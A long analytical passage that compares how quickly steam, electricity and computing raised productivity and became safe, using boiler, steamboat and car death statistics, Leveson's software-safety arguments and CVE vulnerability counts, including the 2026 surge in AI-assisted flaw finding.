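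The energy savings were almost beside the point. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making most products, so a factory that switched cut its total costs by less than 1%. The larger gains came from the freedom to rearrange the building. Without shafts overhead, owners could put machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere, and move one machine without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901, wrote that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. (The reports came from people keen enough to describe their factories at engineering meetings, so the average gain was probably smaller.)

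Most owners waited 20 years, even though the gains were already large in 1901. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to existing factories, which were designed around shafts and still worked, so it did not pay to scrap them. Unit drive was also expensive. Each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. The real price of electricity fell substantially only from about 1914–17, when regional utilities were overtaking the generators that factories ran for themselves. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to put up new buildings, though some never did. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that turned its old shafts with electric motors until 1962.

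Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

David and Wright credit higher wages as well as electricity for the rise in productivity. More than a million Europeans a year migrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war and then the laws of the early 1920s ended mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to waste less labour. The 40-year lag therefore partly reflects a world war, immigration law and the regulation of utilities. David (1989) acknowledged that the analogy between the dynamo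 and the computer would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 points a year to American growth over 1899–1929 and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s. About 0.7 of the 0.98 is a spillover, meaning a gain that factories got from electric motors beyond what the motors earned as capital. Crafts took the spillover from a statistical comparison of industries by David and Wright, who estimated that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing, then about 30% of the economy. Without that result, the estimate for the 1920s would be about 0.3 points.

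### Computers in the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why anyone expected more so soon. The table compares his estimates, in percentage points a year.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|
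| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.41 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Information technology, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Information technology, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The American economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made the underlying estimates for information technology, which here means computers, software and communications equipment. In the years Solow was joking about, it already contributed more to productivity growth than steam ever had. Output per hour in American business grew by only 1.36% a year in 1974–90, and information technology accounted for half of that. Computers were raising productivity, but growth from most other sources was so weak that the total was low.

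Steam's yearly contributions add up to about 26 percentage points over the 150 years from 1760 to 1910, and information technology's add up to about 27 points over the 28 years from 1974 to 2001. In 2004 Crafts thought it was too early to say which technology would have the larger total effect, but on his own numbers information technology had already matched steam's total in less than a fifth of the time.

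### Objections to the estimates

These comparisons depend on choices that other economists have made differently, and the estimates vary most for computing. The Independent reported a 1999 paper in which Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh put the contribution of computers alone at 0.11 points a year in 1973–90 and 0.16 in 1990–96. Their later study added software and communications equipment and put the contribution of this capital at 0.32 points a year in 1973–90, against 0.52 in the figures Crafts used. Their figure is lower mostly because they defined national income more broadly, to include the services that households get from their own durable goods, which made computing's share of income smaller.

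If the lowest of these figures, 0.11, is right, computing in its early decades did not raise productivity faster than steam did at its peak. But 0.11 is still at least five times steam's 0.01 to 0.02 in the 60 years after 1770. The evidence that computing raised productivity sooner than steam is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had a larger effect.

Computing also benefits from how statisticians measure prices. When computers double in power but sell for the same price, American statisticians record a fall in price. Nobody has made that adjustment for steam engines. Crafts compared American price data with British data compiled the older way and estimated that the adjustment adds a little less than 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution. Subtracting that leaves about 0.5 for 1974–90, which is above steam's peak and close to electricity's average for 1899–1929.

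Robert Fogel, who studied American railways in the 1960s, would have objected to the first term of the formula. If investors had not put their money into railways, they would have put it elsewhere and earned a normal return, so only the second term is a real gain. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, accepts this as a reasonable alternative, and many economists would probably want an answer somewhere between the two. If only productivity gains are counted, steam contributed 0.21 points a year in its best period, electricity 0.30 in 1899–1929, and information technology 0.27 in 1974–90 and 0.77 in 1996–2001. Steam still comes last, but electricity and early computing are nearly equal.

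The estimates for steam leave out spillovers, so they could understate its effect. Crafts tested this by crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860. That adds 0.22 points a year, which brings steam's total for 1830–60 to only about 0.5. This is generous, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. The test is less informative about the period after 1850. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg have argued that the Corliss engine, an efficient American design with better valves, helped manufacturers move to cities and build larger plants, but no one has reliably measured this effect.

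The economist Richard Nelson raised a more basic problem in 1981. Growth accounting adds up causes as if each worked alone, but new machines and new methods are often worthwhile only in combination. An electric motor in an old factory saved a little coal, and a single-storey layout was hard to run from overhead shafts. Together, the motor and the layout raised output a great deal, and there is no correct way to divide the gain between them. The dates at which productivity accelerated come from the totals, so this problem does not affect them, but a figure such as "electricity added 0.98 points" is partly a convention.

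### The surge of 1995 to 2004 and the slowdown

Productivity growth eventually sped up. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated in 2017 that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015.

Some economists, including Robert Gordon, doubted the surge while it was happening. In *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), Gordon rejected the comparison with the inventions of the late nineteenth century. He attributed part of the acceleration to the business cycle and the rest to the manufacture of durable goods, including computers, and found no revival in the 88% of the private economy outside that sector. Growth remained fast through the recession of 2001, which counts against a purely cyclical explanation, but the slowdown after 2004 supports his wider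 doubt about how long it would last. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found in 2014 that the slowdown had begun before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He saw this as a return to normal after a decade of unusual gains.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson interpret such swings differently. They argue that a general-purpose technology requires work, such as training staff and redesigning jobs, before it raises productivity. National accounts record most of the cost of this work but little of its value.

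Suppose 100 workers make one unit each a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around a new computer system. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the accounts include the ten workers' hours but not the redesign they produced. The next year all 100 go back to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22%, which overstates the improvement because the firm is now using a valuable asset that the accounts never recorded. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

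Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after including the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. If they are right, computing raised productivity more than official figures show, and probably more steadily, because some of the surge may have come from work that firms did in the slow years before it. The weakness of the J-curve is that it is much easier to recognise afterwards, because productivity dips in the same way when a firm's redesign fails or an economy's new technology disappoints.

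### Faster than steam, but brief

Crafts's 2002 paper concluded that the wait for a significant gain from a new general-purpose technology had shortened over time. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) still describes the lag as substantial only for steam and electricity. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, goes further and calls the gains from information technology unprecedented in speed and size. To check the claim about speed, the table shows the number of years from several starting points to the beginning of each technology's strongest period.

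| Technology (start of strongest period) | Counted from | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (1850) | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 138 |
| | Watt's patent, 1769 | 81 |
| | High-pressure engines, 1800 | 50 |
| Electricity (1919) | Faraday's discovery, 1831 | 88 |
| | First power stations, 1882 | 37 |
| Computing (1995) | First programs, 1944 | 51 |
| | First computers on sale, 1951 | 44 |
| | Microprocessor, 1971 | 24 |
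| | Mass-market PCs, 1977 | 18 |

Measured from the year businesses could first buy the technology, steam took 138 years to raise productivity, electricity took 37 and computing took 44. Computing was about three times as fast as steam but no faster than electricity. It looks faster than electricity only if the count begins with the microprocessor, which improved a machine that firms had already been buying for 20 years.

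Computing added more to growth before its surge than electricity did before its own. Crafts's figures imply that electricity added about 0.35 percentage points a year between 1899 and 1919, roughly half of what information technology added in 1974–90, when it was about the same age. He thinks the electricity figure is too high because he had to use capital shares from 1925 for the whole period.

There is an equally strong case that computing's gains were brief. Steam added more than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for 60 years after 1850, and David and Wright regard the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Computing's surge lasted about ten years. But ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% left American output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the economy kept that gain when growth slowed after 2004.

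The long forecast's second premise is that information technology is maturing at least as slowly as its predecessors, but it is maturing faster than steam did and about as fast as electricity did. The first premise holds up better, since even electricity, the quickest of the three, took nearly four decades to get from its first sale to its best years. But electricity was delayed until owners wore out their old factories, and a newer technology will take as long only if something similar delays it.

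## How steam boilers and cars became safe

Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1870. In the same two decades, recorded boiler explosions killed about 1,200 people in Britain, more than three times as many as in the previous fifty years. Better record-keeping explains some of the increase, but steam was clearly still becoming more dangerous while it was raising productivity. When it became safe depends on the country and the kind of boiler.

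### Why boilers burst

*The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) reports that eighteenth-century boilers seldom worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines in which steam pushed the piston directly. These engines needed much higher pressure, and Trevithick and others soon went above 30 pounds. They were cheap to run, so by the 1840s Britain had thousands of high-pressure boilers, many of them too weak for the pressure.

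In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten (1872), chief engineer of a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, explains why even a small tear was so destructive. Water under pressure in a boiler is much hotter than water can be in the open air. When a plate tears and the pressure drops, the whole body of water starts turning to steam, and the steam rips the boiler apart. In 1865 a boiler in Walsall, little more than five feet long, flew across several streets.

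Many people at the time believed instead that steam could split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated. An inquest jury in Leicester still accepted this theory in 1866, although Marten blamed a manhole that had weakened the shell. Some owners also thought strengthening rings unnecessary even after the internal tubes had collapsed in one boiler after another along a row.

Marten collected records of 1,046 explosions and assigned causes to 649, though he warned that many of the causes were probably wrong. In 389 cases the boiler itself was at fault because of worn or corroded plates, bad construction, or a collapsed internal tube. Excess pressure caused 137, sometimes because somebody had deliberately wedged or overloaded the safety valve. Most of the rest happened because the water was low or because scale kept it away from the hot plates. Leveson points out that owners and operators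 took most of the blame and designers very little. If Marten's tally is even roughly right, that was unfair in most cases.

Operators were still often dangerous. Bartrip describes men who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

### American steamboats, 1816 to 1860

In the United States, high-pressure steam first spread widely on riverboats. The most familiar statistic about them is the Commissioner of Patents' estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097 between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) uses shipping directories to correct the old newspaper counts for the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) and reports the results per million person-miles, counting passengers and crew.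 Multiplying the paper's rates by its mileage gives 189 explosions and 1,724 deaths for 1825–48. The Commissioner's figures also cover eastern boats and nine earlier years, so his estimate of 233 explosions looks about right. His death toll may be too low, because the historian Louis Hunter put it at about 3,270.

The same data show how the danger changed over time.

| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
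|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 3.4 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
| 1830–39 | 8.0 | 92 | 21 | 243 |
| 1840–52 | 11.1 | 114 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 5.9 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions per mile fell from the beginning, but river traffic grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, so the number of explosions and deaths kept rising until the 1850s. Newspaper readers saw a problem that was getting worse, while a passenger on any given trip was becoming safer. Deaths per mile are a noisier measure, because a single disaster can dominate a year. (The figure for the 1830s is probably also a little too high. The mileage for 1830 is identical to that for 1828, although tonnage had grown by more than a quarter, which looks like a copying error.)

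Better machinery accounted for part of the improvement. Most explosions happened at or near docks because the pump that supplied the boiler with water ran off the main shaft and stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire went on burning. The water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. In the years before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate pump, called the "doctor", that kept working at the dock. Boilermakers also replaced brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and glass gauges let engineers see the water level.

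Scientific research was slower to have an effect. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to study boilers, in what historians regard as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 the Institute's team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. It found that water does not split into gases inside a boiler and that a boiler can explode without a sudden rise in pressure. Many engineers had believed that water injected into a hot, nearly dry boiler would flash into steam and burst it, but in the experiments the pressure fell. Few people on the rivers read the findings, because the Institute printed only 500 copies besides the version in its journal. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts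 from them.

The first safety laws also worked badly. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but each state's law covered only travel within its borders, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress acted in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Its law required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria and made the boat owner pay their $5 fee, so inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, but this helped few victims, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

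The 1852 law was much stricter. It set up a federal inspection service, whose officers had to test each passenger boat's boilers once a year by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Cold water under pressure stores little energy, so a weak boiler leaks instead of exploding. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a safety valve in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers and pilots. Many western boat owners wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it.

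Langlois and colleagues tested both laws by fitting a trend to explosions per mile, adjusting for crowding and the age of the fleet, and checking whether the trend dropped after each law. They found no drop after 1838. After 1852, explosions were about 65% below the trend and deaths about 83% below it. The drop disappeared when they moved its assumed date to 1848 or 1850, and weakened when they moved it to 1854 or 1856.

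This is good evidence that something changed in about 1852. The law is the most likely cause because a pressure test directly catches weak plates, though the doctor pump and the 1849 report arrived at nearly the same time. The evidence that steamboats would have stayed dangerous without the law is weaker. According to their projection, the old trend alone would have produced over four times as many explosions per mile as actually happened in 1853, but only 1.7 times as many in 1860. At that pace, the explosion rate would have fallen to the actual 1853 level in about 1864, so the law seems to have brought that level of safety roughly a decade sooner.

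The law did not prevent the worst disaster, in April 1865, when the *Sultana*, heavily overloaded with released Union prisoners, blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. Design World attributes the explosion partly to the load, which made the boat sway so that water in the underfilled boilers splashed onto overheated metal. The accident killed more people than all the western explosions of 1853–60, so a table that ended in 1865 would look much worse.

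### Britain without compulsory inspection

A committee of the British Parliament recommended inspecting passenger steamships' boilers in 1817, but the recommendation had no effect. By the 1850s Parliament regulated boilers on passenger ships and trains, but anyone could install a boiler almost anywhere else on land. Recorded explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 71 people a year. Witnesses in 1870 estimated that Britain had 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, so at the rate of the 1860s about one in every 2,000 to 4,000 exploded each year.

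Boiler owners began to organise inspection themselves. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester whose members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler for regular inspections. He openly hoped to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". From 1859, insurance companies sold inspection together with insurance, and competition from them pushed the association to guarantee the boilers it had inspected.

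In 1870, however, private inspectors were visiting fewer than one boiler in five, and some witnesses thought the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones anyway. An inspector could not condemn a dangerous boiler. His company could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept using the boiler, sometimes with disastrous results.

Deaths fell all the same, to an average of 31 a year in 1882–85, even though Britain was using many more boilers. Parliament passed its first general law on land boilers, the *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882*, after deaths had peaked. The act made owners report an explosion within 24 hours and allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to investigate, but it did not require preventive inspections.

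Bartrip thinks better engineering probably explains much of the fall. From 1865, makers began replacing wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger under tension, and in the 1870s drilled holes and machine riveting became normal. He also lists private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The decline began in about 1870, so neither the 1880 Act nor the 1882 Act can have started it.

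Leveson writes that high standards "were finally enforced in Britain" late in the century. If she means enforced by the state, Bartrip's account does not support her for the years when most of the improvement happened. Insurers and manufacturers did a great deal before the government did.

### The same boiler in two countries

Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905. Both figures seem to come from a single source, a 1966 article by the historian John Burke, but they fit earlier counts. British deaths were already down to 24 in 1884. In the United States, the Hartford boiler insurance company counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

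Adjusting for population makes the gap smaller, but it is still large. The United States had about 84 million people in 1905 and Britain about 43 million, so Americans were dying in boiler explosions at about 14 times the British rate, up from less than four times around 1880. Over that period, the American rate fell only from about 5.2 to 4.6 deaths per million people, while the British rate fell from about 1.4 to 0.3. American industry was growing quickly, so the risk per boiler there probably fell more than the death rate per person did.

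Britain and America had the same steel and the same understanding of boilers by then. The American law of 1852 covered steamboats but not locomotives or factory boilers. Railway Wonders of the World's *A Safety Locomotive Boiler* calls locomotive explosions very rare in Britain and puts the American average at one a week. *The Locomotive Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection 1890* (2019), a thread on a railway forum, reproduces a 1904 account of an American engine attendant who had a second-hand boiler rated for 70 pounds and carefully kept the pressure from going beyond 130.

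In Britain, the Board of Trade's inquiries made carelessness with boilers expensive. One of its annual reports lists four formal investigations. In three of them the court blamed people connected with the boiler, and it ordered payments of a total of £780 in costs.

Private inspection had limits in the United States too. American Machinist described a well-made, well-kept boiler that blew up at its usual pressure of 90 pounds, killing its fireman and the insurer's inspector, who had been in the room for less than five minutes.

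In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010) reproduces the insurer's account, which described a whole country in shock. Massachusetts then wrote strict boiler rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a uniform code that states gradually adopted.

If "safe" means that deaths had fallen a long way and stayed down in ordinary years, American passenger steamboats became safe in about 1853, British land boilers in the 1880s, and American land boilers no earlier than the 1910s. Counting from 1800, basically the same technology took about 50, 80 and 110 years. Economic incentives and institutions explain much of the spread, so it makes little sense to give a single figure for how long steam took to become safe.

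Caution also had drawbacks. Leveson notes that British engineers who criticised American boilers worked under electrical rules so strict that some people blamed them for Britain's slow adoption of electricity. The Americans electrified faster and accepted more accidents.

### Cars

Langlois and colleagues also reproduce the National Safety Council's figures for American car deaths.

| Year | Deaths per billion vehicle-miles |
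|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 182 |
| 1933–37 | 156 |
| 1943–47 | 105 |
| 1957 | 60 |
| 1967 | 55 |
| 1977 | 34 |
| 1987 | 26 |

The rate fell to a seventh of its starting level in about 60 years, halving roughly every 22 years. It has roughly halved again since, to about 13 in 2023 on the federal government's slightly different count. As with steamboats, total deaths kept rising long after each mile had begun to get safer, and peaked only in 1972. Between 1853 and 1860, steamboat explosions killed about as many people per mile as cars did in 1987. That comparison makes steamboats look safer relative to cars than they were, because it leaves out fires and sinkings and because a car often carries more than one person.

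Congress first gave the federal government general power to set safety standards for cars in 1966. By 1967 the death rate had already fallen by 70%, so most of the early gains came from other changes, probably including better brakes and tyres, better roads and more experienced drivers. The rate fell by only 8% between 1957 and 1967, then by 39% in the next ten years, the fastest fall in the table. The timing of this faster fall fits the requirement, from the 1968 model year, that new cars have seat belts and steering columns that gave way in a crash.

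But in the same decade the government also opened much of the Interstate network, which separates opposing traffic and has no crossings, and in 1974 it imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The death rate alone is not enough to determine how much each change contributed.

Courts had also been giving manufacturers more reason to make cars safe. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver whose wheel had collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. In a 1968 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court ruled that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, even if the car did not cause it. Until then, carmakers could argue that crashes were not an intended use of a car.

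On the mailing list in 2006, coderman said the car had matured over the 80 years to 1965. The death rate was almost flat then, but it has since fallen by about three-quarters. For safety, 1965 was closer to the start of a second round of improvement than to the end of the process.

### Leveson's parallel

In her 1992 paper, Leveson argued that software was at the same stage as boilers in the early nineteenth century, because engineers were building systems faster than they were learning why those systems failed. She compared two computerised shutdown systems for nuclear reactors. Ontario Hydro's had about 6,000 lines of very simple code with hardware backups, and engineers could check it thoroughly. The system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and 300 to 400 microprocessors, too much for any sophisticated verification method to handle.

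She also found a software equivalent of the boilermakers' failed safety devices. Engineers had fitted boilers with lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. In software, some engineers had separate teams write the same program and let the computer take the majority answer, a method hardware designers had long used against parts that wear out at random. It works only if the copies fail independently, and experiments cast doubt on whether programs do, since different teams can make the same mistake.

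In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) repeated the parallel as a general pattern in which inventions get ahead of the science, accidents increase, and the danger falls once the science catches up. If software follows this pattern, it should become safe when researchers work out what makes it fail.

Her own accident reviews make this hard to believe. Boilers mostly failed because a component broke, but in the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander every component did what its designers had specified. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of her review, describes both failures. Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, with specification and design errors that destroyed the rocket. The lander's touchdown sensors were known to send a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements omitted this. The lander's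 computer probably mistook the signal for a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, meaning mistakes about what the program should do, and very few from coding errors. Much of the Therac-25's software came from the Therac-20, an earlier machine whose hardware had made the same flaws harmless.

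This is a different kind of problem from weak iron. A boiler that holds 165 pounds of pressure in an inspector's test will probably hold 110, because its plates have already survived a greater strain. Programs have no such margin, since a program that handles an input of 165 correctly may still fail at 110. It may also pass every test and still not do what its users need. No discovery about materials will fix that, so the weakest part of Leveson's argument is its prediction of a scientific cure.

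The part about people has held up much better. Leveson found in 2017 that engineers were still replacing hardware safety devices with software, as the Therac-25's designers had done, and that companies still blamed operators for mistakes caused by confusing designs and treated made-up probabilities as proof of safety. Most of these practices had parallels among steamboat owners.

The submarine programme that she recommends as a model also resembles the 1852 law. Before 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. It then created SUBSAFE, a programme that accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, and by 2017 it had lost no submarine in the programme. The change depended on the Navy's willingness to pay for checking and to refuse boats that failed, and did not have to wait for decades of new science.

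The largest gap in the parallel is the lack of an accident rate for software. Leveson's judgement that little changed in 30 years concerns engineering practice, and she supports it with individual accidents. In 1848, the same method would have made steamboats seem to be getting more dangerous, because disasters were more frequent, although the risk per mile from explosions had fallen by about three-quarters since the 1820s. Software accidents lack even a reliable total. Jones (2018), in *A Fire Code for Software?*, repeats a second-hand estimate of 200 people killed or permanently injured a year and remarks that nobody notices deaths that happen one at a time.

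Aviation does keep proper counts. Langlois and colleagues mention that the public thought flying was becoming more dangerous in the 1980s, when it was becoming safer. Software controls far more of an airliner now than it did then, and the death rate per mile has kept falling. This record shows that a machine can become safer while it depends more on software, even if engineers keep making the mistakes that Leveson describes. It does not show that ordinary software is safe, because aviation regulators demand unusually expensive checking.

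## What the record of software flaws shows

Software may lack an accident rate, but it has a very large public list of flaws. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, has given a number to each disclosed vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use). The list grew faster in 2026 than ever before, and some of its newest entries are mistakes of a kind that engineers described more than fifty years ago. These facts are weak evidence for the long forecast's premise that information technology is maturing slowly. Better evidence comes from studies that follow particular programs for years. Flaws in old code disappear slowly, and programmers on most projects don't seem to be adding fewer new ones, but those on one very large project have nearly stopped adding the kind that used to make up three-quarters of its total.

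### Buffer overflows since 1972

A program that takes your name as input stores it in a strip of memory called a buffer, with room for perhaps 20 letters. The next strip may hold something else, such as the address of the instruction the computer should carry out next. Some programming languages, including C, do not check whether the name fits. If you type 30 letters, the last ten overwrite whatever is in the next strip. Usually the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses those ten letters carefully can put a different address there, and the computer may then follow the attacker's instructions.

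James P. Anderson described this danger in 1972, in a study of computer security for the US Air Force. He explained that if a system routine copied data without properly checking where it was going, a user could overwrite part of the program that controlled the machine and take the machine over. Programming languages that prevent this by automatically checking the length of data already existed.

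In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. One way it got in was through a service that reported who was using a machine. The service had room for a request of 512 characters, and the worm sent 536. The worm is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but this figure was little more than a guess.

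When KT complained on a mailing list in 2006 that buffer overflows were still breaking software, they were the most common flaw in the advisories published by operating system makers. They still occur, though, and in November 2026 Google fixed 216 flaws in Android, the most severe of which was a buffer overflow in the code that makes preview images, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). The file containing that code carries a copyright notice from 2017, 45 years after Anderson's warning.

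Although this is probably the best single fact supporting the view that software security never matures, it shows only that programmers still make the mistake, not how often. Americans still die in car crashes, but at about a fourteenth of the 1920s rate per mile. To judge whether software is improving, we need something like a rate.

### Why the yearly count is a poor measure

The most widely quoted measure of software flaws is the number of new CVE entries each year. The figures below for 2025 and 2026 come from *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen 2026), and the rounded figures for earlier years come from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

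| Year | New CVE entries |
|---|---|
| 2006 | about 6,600 |
| 2016 | about 6,400 |
| 2017 | about 14,700 |
| 2020 | about 18,000 |
| 2023 | about 29,000 |
| 2024 | about 40,000 |
| 2025 | 48,150 |
| 2026 (to mid-November) | 97,664 or 100,222 |

The two figures for 2026 come from different trackers, CVE.ICU and the security firm VulnCheck. If the count measured the quality of software, programmers would have made no progress and no mess between 2006 and 2016, become more than twice as careless in 2017, and done it again in 2026. That isn't believable. The count depends on at least three things:

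published flaws = lines of code in use × flaws per line × share of flaws that someone finds and reports

Suppose the world uses 10 million lines of code with 10 flaws per million lines, and people find all 100 flaws. Years later the world uses 100 million lines, and more careful programming has cut the rate to 2 flaws per million. If people again find every flaw, the count doubles to 200, even though the flaw rate has fallen by four-fifths. If they found only a fifth of the flaws at the beginning and three-fifths at the end, the count would rise sixfold, from 20 to 120.

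The biggest change in 2026 was clearly in how hard people searched for flaws. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for the desktop version of its Chrome browser between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. The increase came from Google looking much harder, not from Chrome becoming 14 times worse in a year. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws in July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that new entries across all software rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The number reached nearly 17,500 in October.

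Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's flood of reported flaws to AI-assisted searching, although his firm found only 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year that were credited to it. Both can be true because a CVE entry has no standard field for how the flaw was found.

Reporting rules have changed as well. The jump in 2017 came soon after CVE's managers let many more organisations issue numbers. In February 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began issuing their own numbers for almost any bug fix that might matter for security. This adds thousands of entries a year without any increase in flaws. But ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) explains that companies that run software on their own servers often fix flaws there without asking for a number, which lowers the count.

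The people who worked with the list knew its weaknesses early. *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* (2006) warns that the data come from an "uncontrolled population" of reports by researchers with different goals. Christey, who worked at MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list, proposed a different test in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006). He suggested ignoring a product's history of bugs and asking how thoroughly people had checked it, who they were, and how complicated the remaining flaws were. His example was Sendmail, an email program notorious for its security holes, whose recent holes had been complex and hard to spot. His test is sensible, but it needs an expert's judgement about each program and does not produce a number that one could plot against time.

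### Does a program get safer as it ages?

One way around these problems is to study a single version of a program, ignoring any code added later, and check whether people find fewer flaws in it each year. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea*, tried something like this in 2004 with four operating systems. In three of them he could not rule out that people went on finding flaws at a constant rate. If that were generally true, decades of patching would have achieved very little, because the supply of flaws would be too large for patching to reduce it noticeably.

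Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, suspected that the problem was Rescorla's database, which did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. They chose to study OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either. They collected all 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each one had appeared.

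Of the 140 flaws, 87 were original flaws, already in the May 1998 version. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence ranges, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. A statistical model of the gaps between reports put the expected pace at one original flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 68% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 still in the code.

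The improvement was slow. Half of the flaws found in the original 1998 code of OpenBSD, one of the world's most security-conscious projects, took at least 2.6 years to come to light. At the end of the study, 61% of the system's lines were unchanged from the 1998 version, so the old code still largely determined its security. Newer code was not obviously better. The next version had 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code, though it added encryption software, which attracts people who hunt for flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of code a version changed and the number of flaws it introduced, but they had only eight versions to compare.

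They admit their main weakness, that reports do not show how many hours people spent searching. The rate could have fallen because people had stopped looking at old code. They also tried seven models and kept the only one that fitted acceptably, so the figure of 42 remaining flaws is much less certain than the fall from 58 to 28.

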